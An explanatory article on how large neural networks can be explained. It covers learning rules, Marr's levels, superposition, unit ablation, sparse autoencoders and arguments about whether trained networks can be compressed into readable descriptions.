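# Explaining large neural networks by their learning rules and connection patterns

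## What a neural network is made of, and the levels at which it can be described

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many copies of one simple part, the unit. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer sets these numbers by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error and adjusting each number slightly to reduce it. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can read every number in it and still be unable to explain why it answers as it does.

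Some researchers describe a neural network unit by unit, identifying what each unit responds to. Others explain a network by what produced it: its architecture, the loss function that training minimised, the learning rule that adjusted its weights, and the training data. Still others look for patterns of connection that recur in trained networks. Neuroscientists try to describe brains in the same ways, but they do not know the learning rule and have mapped only part of the wiring.

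### Units, weights and one step of gradient descent

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, which is the strength of one connection, then adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is called the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still depend on the input. Most networks also have a few other adjustable numbers, such as a constant added to each unit's sum. Anything that training adjusts is called a parameter.

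A network with two weights is enough to show how training works. It has one input x, one hidden unit with activation h, and one output y:

h = max(0, w₁x)

y = w₂h

Suppose w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 3, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 5. The hidden activation is 1 and the output y is 3, which is 2 too low. Training needs a single number that measures the error, such as half its square, L = ½(y − 5)², which equals 2 here. This number is the loss, and the rule for computing it is the objective.

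Gradient descent is a learning rule. For each weight, it takes the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The two rates are:

∂L/∂w₂ = (y − 5) × h = −2 × 1 = −2

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − 5) × w₂ × x = −2 × 3 × 2 = −12

Both are negative, so both weights should rise. With a step size of 0.01, w₂ goes from 3 to 3.02 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.62. The output for the same input is now about 3.74, and the loss has dropped from 2 to about 0.79. Ten more steps bring the output to within 0.01 of the target, with w₁ at about 0.81 and w₂ at about 3.06.

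The rate for w₁ includes w₂ because the first weight affects the loss only through the hidden unit and the connection after it, so its share of the error depends on that connection's strength. Working out such shares is called credit assignment, and backpropagation is the standard method. It starts at the output, where the error is −2. Multiplying by w₂ gives the rate for the hidden activation, −6, and multiplying that by x gives −12 for w₁. In a network with many units per layer, backpropagation adds up the contributions that come back along all of a unit's outgoing connections, then moves to the previous layer.

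Cruder methods can estimate the same numbers. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes the "twiddle" algorithm, which nudges one weight, runs the network again and checks whether the loss fell. Nudging w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the loss from 2 to about 1.988, a slope of roughly −12, which agrees with backpropagation. But each weight needs its own extra run, so a network with seven billion weights would need seven billion extra runs for a single update. Nudging every weight at once takes only one extra run, but the effect of each weight is then hard to separate from the effects of all the others. The resulting estimates are so noisy that the network learns at about the same rate per run as when weights are nudged one at a time. Backpropagation computes every slope exactly, for a given example, with one forward pass and one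 backward pass.

### The transformer in outline

Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe briefly in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. In OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model with seven billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026).

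Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part is made up of ordinary units like those above and processes each token's vector separately. The second part is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds together information from those tokens in those proportions. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" might begin with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

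Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat each token's vector as a running total, which they call the residual stream. The heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its result to the total:

vector after attention = vector before + sum of the heads' results

vector after the layer = vector after attention + feed-forward result

Textbooks usually join the attention heads' outputs end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Summing each head's separate contribution is mathematically the same, but makes it much easier to study one head on its own. It also shows how a head in layer 20 can use what a head in layer 3 added.

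At the end, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training objective is to give a high probability to the token that came next in the training text, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. Developers then usually train the model further so that it follows instructions, gives answers that human raters prefer, or reasons at length before it answers.

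### The four ingredients

The tiny network and the large one need the same four things before training can begin.

| Ingredient | What it is | Two-weight network | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The plan of units and their possible connections | One hidden unit, one output | A transformer with 32 layers |
| Objective | The quantity that training minimises | Half the squared error | Next-token loss |
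| Learning rule | The formula that changes each weight | Gradient descent, step size 0.01 | A variant of gradient descent |
| Training data | The examples | One pair: input 2, output 5 | About 4 trillion tokens of text |

The designers write down all four, but not the weights, which training produces. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the next models in the same family, gives the training code, the stages of the data, the schedule of step sizes and tables of settings. Companies with closed models have equivalent documents but mostly keep them private.

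Nobody chose 0.81 and 3.06 in the small example either, and the four ingredients do not fully determine those values. If w₁ starts at 3 and w₂ at 0.5, the same eleven steps lead to 3.06 for w₁ and 0.81 for w₂. The two networks give the same output for every input. Recovering the exact weights also requires the starting values, which developers normally draw at random.

### Marr's three levels

The usual framework for classifying explanations comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. Marr held that one has to understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a cash register.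 At the computational level it does addition, which is the right operation because the order of the items should not change the bill. At the algorithmic level it may add digits from the right and carry, and at the implementation level it may use gears or a chip.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. They put the training objective at the computational level, on the grounds that people wrote it and it is the one thing about these systems they understand well. They infer from next-token prediction that a model should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text. They also compare models with ideal solutions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one, but judgments from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, systematically miss that total, much as human judgments do.

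At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues infer representations from behaviour, as psychologists do with people. When researchers asked a language model to rate the similarity of pairs of musical tones, the ratings fell as the tones moved apart and rose again at the octave. A spiral best fits both these ratings and human ones. The units and weights belong to the implementation level, where researchers can intervene directly, for instance by replacing the activations at one place in the network and checking whether the output changes.

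*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends studying trained networks at the same three levels, but acknowledges that a single study may not cover them all.

### How a network arose and how it works

Language models keep showing abilities that nobody predicted from their objective, data and architecture, even though all three levels can seem to be already known. Keller and Eisenmann make the case that they are known: the hardware is logic gates, the procedure is a series of matrix multiplications, and the problem is whatever the loss function specifies. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) calls this way of filling in the levels trivial. Naming the vectors as the representation and the run of the network as the algorithm doesn't explain what the vectors stand for or what procedure the multiplications carry out.

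The learning rule has no obvious place in the scheme. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) tried to find one in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. Their first case was DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. They put its goal of maximising reward at the computational level and its method of learning from reward at the algorithmic level. They put the formula for updating the weights at the implementation level, together with the architecture, which split the learning procedure across two levels. When they considered convolutional networks, an architecture for images, on their own, they moved the architecture up to the algorithmic level. They expected readers to disagree with their placements and thought the disagreement useful. Ku and colleagues' table of the levels has an entry for the training objective but none for the learning rule.

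Tomaso Poggio, who wrote the original statement of the levels with Marr in the 1970s, thought that the scheme itself was at fault. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, called the absence of learning a "surprising omission" and proposed adding it above the computational level, with evolution above that. One could even argue, he wrote, that a description of the learning algorithms and their built-in assumptions is deeper and more useful than a description of what they end up learning. (He did not have today's networks in mind. The same paper dismisses deep learning as probably "just a distraction".)

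Poggio printed two objections from colleagues at the end. Keith Nishihara replied that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it should have its own three levels. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone could completely describe a system at the "learning" level, and doubted that it was a level in Marr's sense. Both seem right, because training a network and running it afterward are separate processes, each with a goal, a procedure and hardware. Hamrick and Mohamed were mostly describing training. Davies and Khakzar make the same point when they call that kind of analysis "orthogonal" to what the network represents.

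The learning rule helps explain how the weights got their values. It doesn't explain how the network uses those values to process an input. In the two-weight example, the trained network multiplies positive inputs by about 2.5 and returns zero for everything else. That is a full account of how it works, and it doesn't mention gradient descent. Someone could set the weights to 0.81 and 3.06 by hand and get a network that behaves identically.

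The history explains why the network multiplies by 2.5, which the finished weights cannot show. The single training example fits many other functions, including "add 3", but the architecture cannot add a constant. Biologists make a similar distinction. In 1963, Niko Tinbergen separated the question of what mechanism produces an animal's behaviour from the question of how the behaviour develops during its life.

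A finished language model computes no loss when it answers a question, so the training objective belongs to a description of how the model was trained rather than of what it computes when it runs. Ku and colleagues expect a system optimised for next-token prediction to behave somewhat like an ideal solution to that problem. This is a claim about the effects of training, and it needs to be tested.

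### Where the approach came from

The proposal to explain brains by their learning process took its modern form in Marblestone, Wayne and Kording's paper. Marblestone and colleagues observed that neuroscientists had concentrated on codes, dynamics and circuits, while machine-learning researchers specified a cost function (another name for the objective), chose a fairly simple architecture and relied on optimisation for the rest. They hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions, that those functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that the optimisation takes place inside an architecture already suited to the problems the animal faces. Their example of a changing cost function is a duckling that first imprints on its parent and then uses the imprinted template to set goals for learning other skills, such as foraging. The first hypothesis requires some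 efficient form of credit assignment in the brain, and researchers still dispute whether neurons have anything like backpropagation.

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards and colleagues (2019), again including Kording, turned this into a general programme. The designers of an artificial network specify its objective function, learning rule and architecture, and they argued that neuroscientists would do well to focus on the same three components. Timothy Lillicrap and Kording went further, concluding that these specifications may be the only description of a trained network short enough for a person to grasp.

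The 2019 list omits the training data. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) includes them, and describes a research programme that varies all four ingredients in artificial networks and tests the results against neural and behavioural data. It also cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses about equally well, which makes it harder to infer the brain's own architecture and objectives from the model that fits best.

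## Why describing single units does not explain a large network

The most direct way to explain a network is to describe what each unit responds to. This has worked fairly well in image networks, where some units respond to curves and others to dog heads or wheels, and researchers have checked a few of them in great detail. It has mostly not worked in large language models, and the number of units is only part of the reason.

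### The length of the list

Llama 3 8B, an openly released language model from Meta, has 458,752 units in its feed-forward layers, according to *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons*. The dataset published with that count has 32 text snippets for every unit, each 64 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 words per unit. Reading that much takes about six minutes. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 23 years to get through every unit, though forty people could do it in seven months.

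Someone with a description of every unit would still not know how the units act together. Llama 3 8B has about 105 billion pairs of feed-forward units. Studying each pair for one minute would take about 880,000 working years, and studying groups of three would add to that.

The list leaves out how the units' outputs are combined, which matters even in a network with two hidden units. Suppose the network has one input x, and its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The first responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, which fully describes what each responds to. The network computes the absolute value of x if its output is h₁ + h₂, but returns x unchanged if its output is h₁ − h₂. These two networks have identical unit descriptions and differ only in the sign of one outgoing weight. Adding every unit's weights to its entry would fix this, but the list would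 then contain most of the model's eight billion parameters.

### Superposition

The list also assumes that each unit has one meaning. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A single unit in a language model might be active for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed that units with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models, and built a very small network to show how polysemantic units could arise.

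Their explanation rests on features, the properties of the input that a network represents. They had trouble defining a feature exactly. Their preferred definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, which they admitted is slightly circular. They treated each feature as a direction in the space of activations, a fixed pattern of activity across many units. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has units if it can tolerate some overlap between them, which is called superposition.

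The toy network squeezes a list of n feature strengths, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each of these directions, and b is a list of adjustable constants. The training data are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, added up over all examples and features:

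L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. If the network had no max function, the loss would behave like the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second term measures the error from interference, which occurs when two features' directions overlap and one active feature makes the other appear slightly active. In a purely linear network, this error always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature once all the dimensions are in use. The max function changes this balance because, when a single feature is active, it turns the negative outputs produced by negative overlaps into zero, so negative interference adds no error.

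A network with two dimensions for five equally important features could give two features a dimension each and leave out the other three. It could store four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and leave out the fifth. Or it could store all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. In the pentagon, each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.31 and with the other two by cos 144° = −0.81. Turning on the first feature at full strength gives the outputs 1, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.31, where the two values of 0.31 are interference.

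The average squared errors for the three arrangements are easy to work out if every stored direction has length one and b is zero:

| Arrangement | Features stored | Error with one feature active, at random strength | Error with two active, both at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 2 | 0.200 | 1.20 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 0.067 | 0.80 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.064 | 0.94 |

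The pentagon is slightly better than the pairs when features appear one at a time and worse when they appear together. It does worst when two features that are not neighbours are active. Each then comes out at only 0.19, and the absent feature between them comes out at 0.62.

Sparsity determines how often that happens. If each feature is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active in about 20% of examples and two or more in 2%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of examples. When features are active nearly all the time, storing only two works best, because the constants in b let the network output an average value for the others.

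The trained networks behaved this way. With five features of unequal importance, Elhage and colleagues found that the network used two perpendicular directions when the data was dense, opposite pairs at 80% sparsity and a pentagon at 90%. When the features were equally important and active 5% of the time, they again got a regular pentagon. When they made one feature about two and a half times rarer than the others, the pentagon abruptly changed to two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. The trained pentagons also had slightly negative constants, which cut off some of the interference, and slightly longer directions to compensate.

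Reading one number at a time fails because of superposition. If the directions of five features form a pentagon, with the first along the first axis, the features at full strength contribute 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to the first hidden number. A value of 0.31 could then come from the first feature at about a third of its strength or from either of its neighbours at full strength, and only the second number can distinguish these cases.

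How far this applies to real models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", where features differ in importance and often occur together. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, cite more recent evidence that trained networks store concepts in superposition.

### Lesions on a fully known chip

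Neuroscientists have long used lesion studies, in which they remove a part and see what breaks. This method seems to avoid the problem of interpreting a unit's responses. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies it and other standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, whose near-twin ran the Atari video game console. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring well enough to simulate every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. They forced each of the chip's 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560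 all three games failed. Another 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

A researcher with only these results might conclude that some of the chip's transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording called this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need during startup and another does not.

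Recording from the transistors was no more informative. Some switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular stimuli, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had a direct role in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A clustering method sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. A statistical test for influence between regions identified some links correctly but missed others, including one from the accumulator to the registers in the game Pitfall. Another method compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and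 writing memory, but the matches explained little about how the chip processes information.

Computer engineering students learn a different kind of explanation, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on a component such as the arithmetic unit, and stores the result in a register. This explanation hardly mentions transistors, and none of the methods produced it.

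Jonas and Kording were cautious about applying their results to brains, which, unlike the chip, are noisy, massively parallel and a product of evolution. They also thought that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition, instead of starting a whole game. A more precise task does give a more precise answer, but choosing one requires some idea of which operations to isolate, and nobody has a design diagram for a trained network or a brain as engineers do for a chip.

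### Deleting units from image networks

Researchers can measure what a unit in a trained network responds to and how the network's performance changes when that unit is removed. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tests whether the first measurement predicts the second in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (a much larger collection). In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the study treats a whole feature map as a single unit. A feature map is one detector applied at every position in the image.

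For each unit, they found the class of image that activated it most and computed its selectivity:

selectivity = (average for that class − average for all other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. The most selective units, which are the easiest to describe, were no more important than the others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers.

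They also deleted growing numbers of units at random. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels broke down after fewer deletions than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same layout and the same CIFAR-10 data, the five that did best on new images withstood more deletions than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise better seem to depend less on any one unit, which makes them harder to explain unit by unit.

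Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied AlexNet, an early and influential image network, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A unit's selectivity was a good predictor of how much its deletion lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

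Both results can be right, as Zhou and colleagues said. A unit that detects beds matters only for the few of the 365 classes that involve beds. This is a fair defence of describing units, at least in image networks, but a single unit still isn't enough to account for how the network recognises a class. Deleting the five most useful units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, so the information was spread over a group of units.

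Deletion can also make a unit look unimportant only because other units do the same job, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns. It also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity in the training objective, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). In a follow-up study, they found that networks whose units were less selective handled corrupted images better.

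Language models can show the same effect in an extreme form. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies a small set of critical units in several models. Masking any one of these units makes almost no difference, but masking the whole set raises perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by several orders of magnitude. A researcher who masked units one at a time would therefore miss their combined importance.

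### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of describing units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe units in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and scored the descriptions. GPT-4 first reads passages of text marked with a unit's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". It then uses only the explanation to predict the unit's activation on each word. The score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations.

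OpenAI, where the team worked, released explanations for all 307,200 units in the feed-forward layers of the largest version of GPT-2. It conceded that the "vast majority" of these explanations scored poorly and that humans wrote better ones. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because units in later layers are harder to describe.

A high score would still show only that an explanation predicts when a unit is active. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the GPT-2 explanations by checking whether a unit was active for all text about the stated concept and no other text. They then intervened on the unit to see whether it affected the model's handling of that concept. Even the explanations with the most confident scores had high error rates, and the units had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

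Polysemantic units would explain at least some of these failures, since no short phrase covers a unit that responds to legal text, DNA and Hebrew. In that case, improving the describer would not help much unless it had something better than single units to describe.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a vector of activations, x, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

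f = max(0, Ax + c)

x̂ = Df + d

Each column of D is a direction, and x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose strengths are not zero. A typical training loss is:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, so the autoencoder reconstructs each vector from only a few features. If the original network stores sparse features in superposition, the columns of D should come to match the directions of those features. In the pentagon example, x would have two numbers and f would have five, and a successful autoencoder would recover the five corners.

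Many of the resulting features are readable. One for the Golden Gate Bridge became famous in 2024, after Anthropic trained autoencoders on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* recounts how the company set this feature artificially high and let the public talk to the altered model, which brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* similarly claims that changing a feature in a public model meaningfully changes the output with little loss of performance. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so this is not independent evidence, but the basic effect is easy to see. Features that affect the output when changed pass a test that most of the GPT-2 explanations failed.

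Describing the features has also become cheap. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source system in which language models write and score the descriptions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. EleutherAI also found the descriptions similar to those that people wrote.

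### Whether the features are the right parts

The main doubt is whether an autoencoder finds features that the network uses or only a convenient way to rewrite its activations. Low reconstruction loss is not enough to tell which. Any two arrows in a plane that do not lie along the same line can be combined to reach every point exactly, if negative amounts are allowed, so perfect reconstruction is no evidence that those two are special. Sparsity is meant to narrow the choice of features, but may not narrow it enough.

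Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading types explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they constrained either the feature directions or the pattern of feature activity to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, they scored 0.69, against 0.72. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features, they scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones, at 0.73 against 0.72.

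The last comparison weakens the argument from steering. If partly random features can also change a model's output in the intended way, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration doesn't prove that the network stores that concept as a separate part. The results don't prove that the bridge feature is an artefact either. They concern average scores, and some features may well be real, but the usual tests don't show which. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can function well without its features being reproducible.

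Other researchers have returned to studying units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, so that "are" rather than "is" follows "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, left the highest-ranked ones unchanged and fixed the rest at their average activation. Leaving about 200 units unchanged preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and fixing only those units removed almost all of it. Using autoencoder features instead of units did not produce a smaller set.

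Units looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because of where researchers measured them. Many comparisons used the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. The individual numbers in that vector are not units in the usual sense, because no nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Rotating the axes of that space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason for a feature to line up with one of those numbers. When Arora and colleagues measured the units' own activations instead, they needed about a hundredth as many parts. A better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

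They also traced how the model answers questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of units represented the intermediate step, and changing them changed the answer. This is good evidence that units in language models are easier to interpret than many researchers had assumed. Using units directly also avoids a problem with autoencoders, whose imperfect reconstructions leave an unexplained error. But the explanation is still a circuit, in which groups of units work together on a particular task, and a list of what each unit responds to would not have revealed it.

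Some researchers divide up the weights instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests this approach on the toy model of superposition, where the correct parts are known in advance to be the columns of W, one for each feature. When a feature is absent, removing its column has almost no effect on the output, even though all the columns share the same hidden dimensions.

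## Whether a trained network can be shortened into something a person can read

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a large trained network has a description a person can read. Researchers who study autoencoder features or circuits instead of single units assume that such a description exists and that they have yet to find it. Lillicrap and Kording begin by noting that a few screens of code can define and train a network that recognises objects or plays Go. Students learn to understand that code, but they cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

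### The argument from compactness

They begin by claiming that people understand a complicated system only through a compact description, or at least that nobody has yet managed otherwise. They also value compact descriptions for practical reasons. Someone who knows an image classifier's architecture, objective and learning rule can adapt them to a new problem, whereas someone with only the finished weights can do little except classify the same kinds of image.

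They then argue that some tasks have compact solutions and others, as far as anyone knows, do not. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short way to judge a Go position at a glance, although people have long written instruction books for the game. Go seems to have a long tail of useful rules, so a player who has learned any few of them would still improve a great deal by learning the rest.

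Lillicrap and Kording also point to the size of Go, which has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, or about 10^1600 if players make only reasonable moves. This is weaker evidence, because a game with a vast number of possible games can still have a short solution. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. Three piles of a thousand objects each allow a vast number of games, but a player can play perfectly by writing the pile sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leaving an even number of ones in every column.

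Image recognition looked hard to shorten into something a person can read, more like Go than tic-tac-toe. Lillicrap and Kording reported that nobody could readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not read even the compressed versions.

They attribute this to how much there is to know about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a person or a network has to store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know megabytes of information about each. A network that matched people would need to store a similar amount, and no notation would make it short.

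Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should study how the brain "learns to work" before they try to explain how it works. They do not claim to have proved that a trained network is unreadable. Someone might invent an intermediate language for describing such networks, but it would pass their test only if a programmer could use it to write a good image recogniser directly, without training a network.

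### The length of the recipe

Information theory offers a way to check how compact the recipe really is. The description length of a file, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Nobody can calculate K in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit. Running the training code on the same data, with the same random seed to fix the starting values and the order of the examples, regenerates the weights. Therefore:

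K(weights) ≤ code + data + seed

(To get exactly the same weights, one would also need matching hardware and software, because the order in which processors add numbers affects the rounding.)

OLMo-2 7B, the open model with seven billion parameters and about four trillion tokens of training text, allows a rough calculation:

| Item | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | A generous allowance, without general-purpose software | 1 megabyte |
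| Random seed | 64 bits | 8 bytes |
| Training data | 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of 100,000 | 8.5 terabytes |
| Finished weights | 16 bits each | 14 gigabytes |

The data account for almost the whole sum and take up about 600 times as much space as the weights. A language model can compress them, because a token it predicts with probability p needs only log₂(1/p) bits. An average loss of 2.08 nats corresponds to 3 bits per token, which would shrink the data to 1.5 terabytes. That is still about a hundred times the size of the weights, so the weights file gives a much better upper limit than the recipe.

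The recipe is short only for someone who already has the data:

K(weights | data) ≤ code + seed ≈ 1 megabyte

The vertical bar means "given". Lillicrap and Kording accept this division. They separate compact principles from data that nobody can compress, and note that reading the images and labels aloud would not convey them to a listener. Their proposal therefore gives a compact description of how data become a network, but not of the trained network itself, and it leaves the contents of the data unexplained.

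Lillicrap and Kording divide the brain in the same way, with the genome setting up the anatomy and learning rules and experience supplying the rest. The human genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses by common estimates, so storing even one bit for each would take more than 10,000 times as much information as the genome contains. But 750 megabytes is still about 750 times the allowance for OLMo's code, so the limit alone does not show that the biological recipe is short enough to read. Lillicrap and Kording expect the true figure to be much lower, because the genome is highly redundant and most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably do not code information for brains. They concede that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts carry.

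Go causes a different problem for their argument. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so its training data came from the rules of the game and its own moves. Its weights have a very short description in the technical sense, because the code, the rules and a seed are enough to regenerate them. An even shorter program could play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation, although no computer could ever finish the search. These descriptions are short because they leave out an enormous amount of computation, which a person would need to follow. The rules of Go fit on a page, so the complexity of the world cannot be the whole reason trained networks are hard to read.

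A person can also know what each line of training code does without knowing why the code produces a capable network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that developers still rely on training methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. Lillicrap and Kording are right that people can use and modify the recipe, but predicting what it will produce is harder.

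### Short descriptions that nobody can read

If a short program can regenerate unreadable weights, then a short description is not enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They still tie understanding to compression, because a good explanation exploits regularities. For example, an equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. But they count a compression as an explanation only if it helps someone understand the phenomenon.

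One method that Lillicrap and Kording cite for shrinking networks is distillation, in which researchers train a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". The teacher's outputs contain more information than the original labels. For a photograph labelled "cat", the teacher might assign a probability of 0.9 to cat, 0.08 to lynx and almost nothing to truck, so the student also learns that cats resemble lynxes. The student can be much smaller than the teacher, but it is still a neural network, with the same problems of interpretation.

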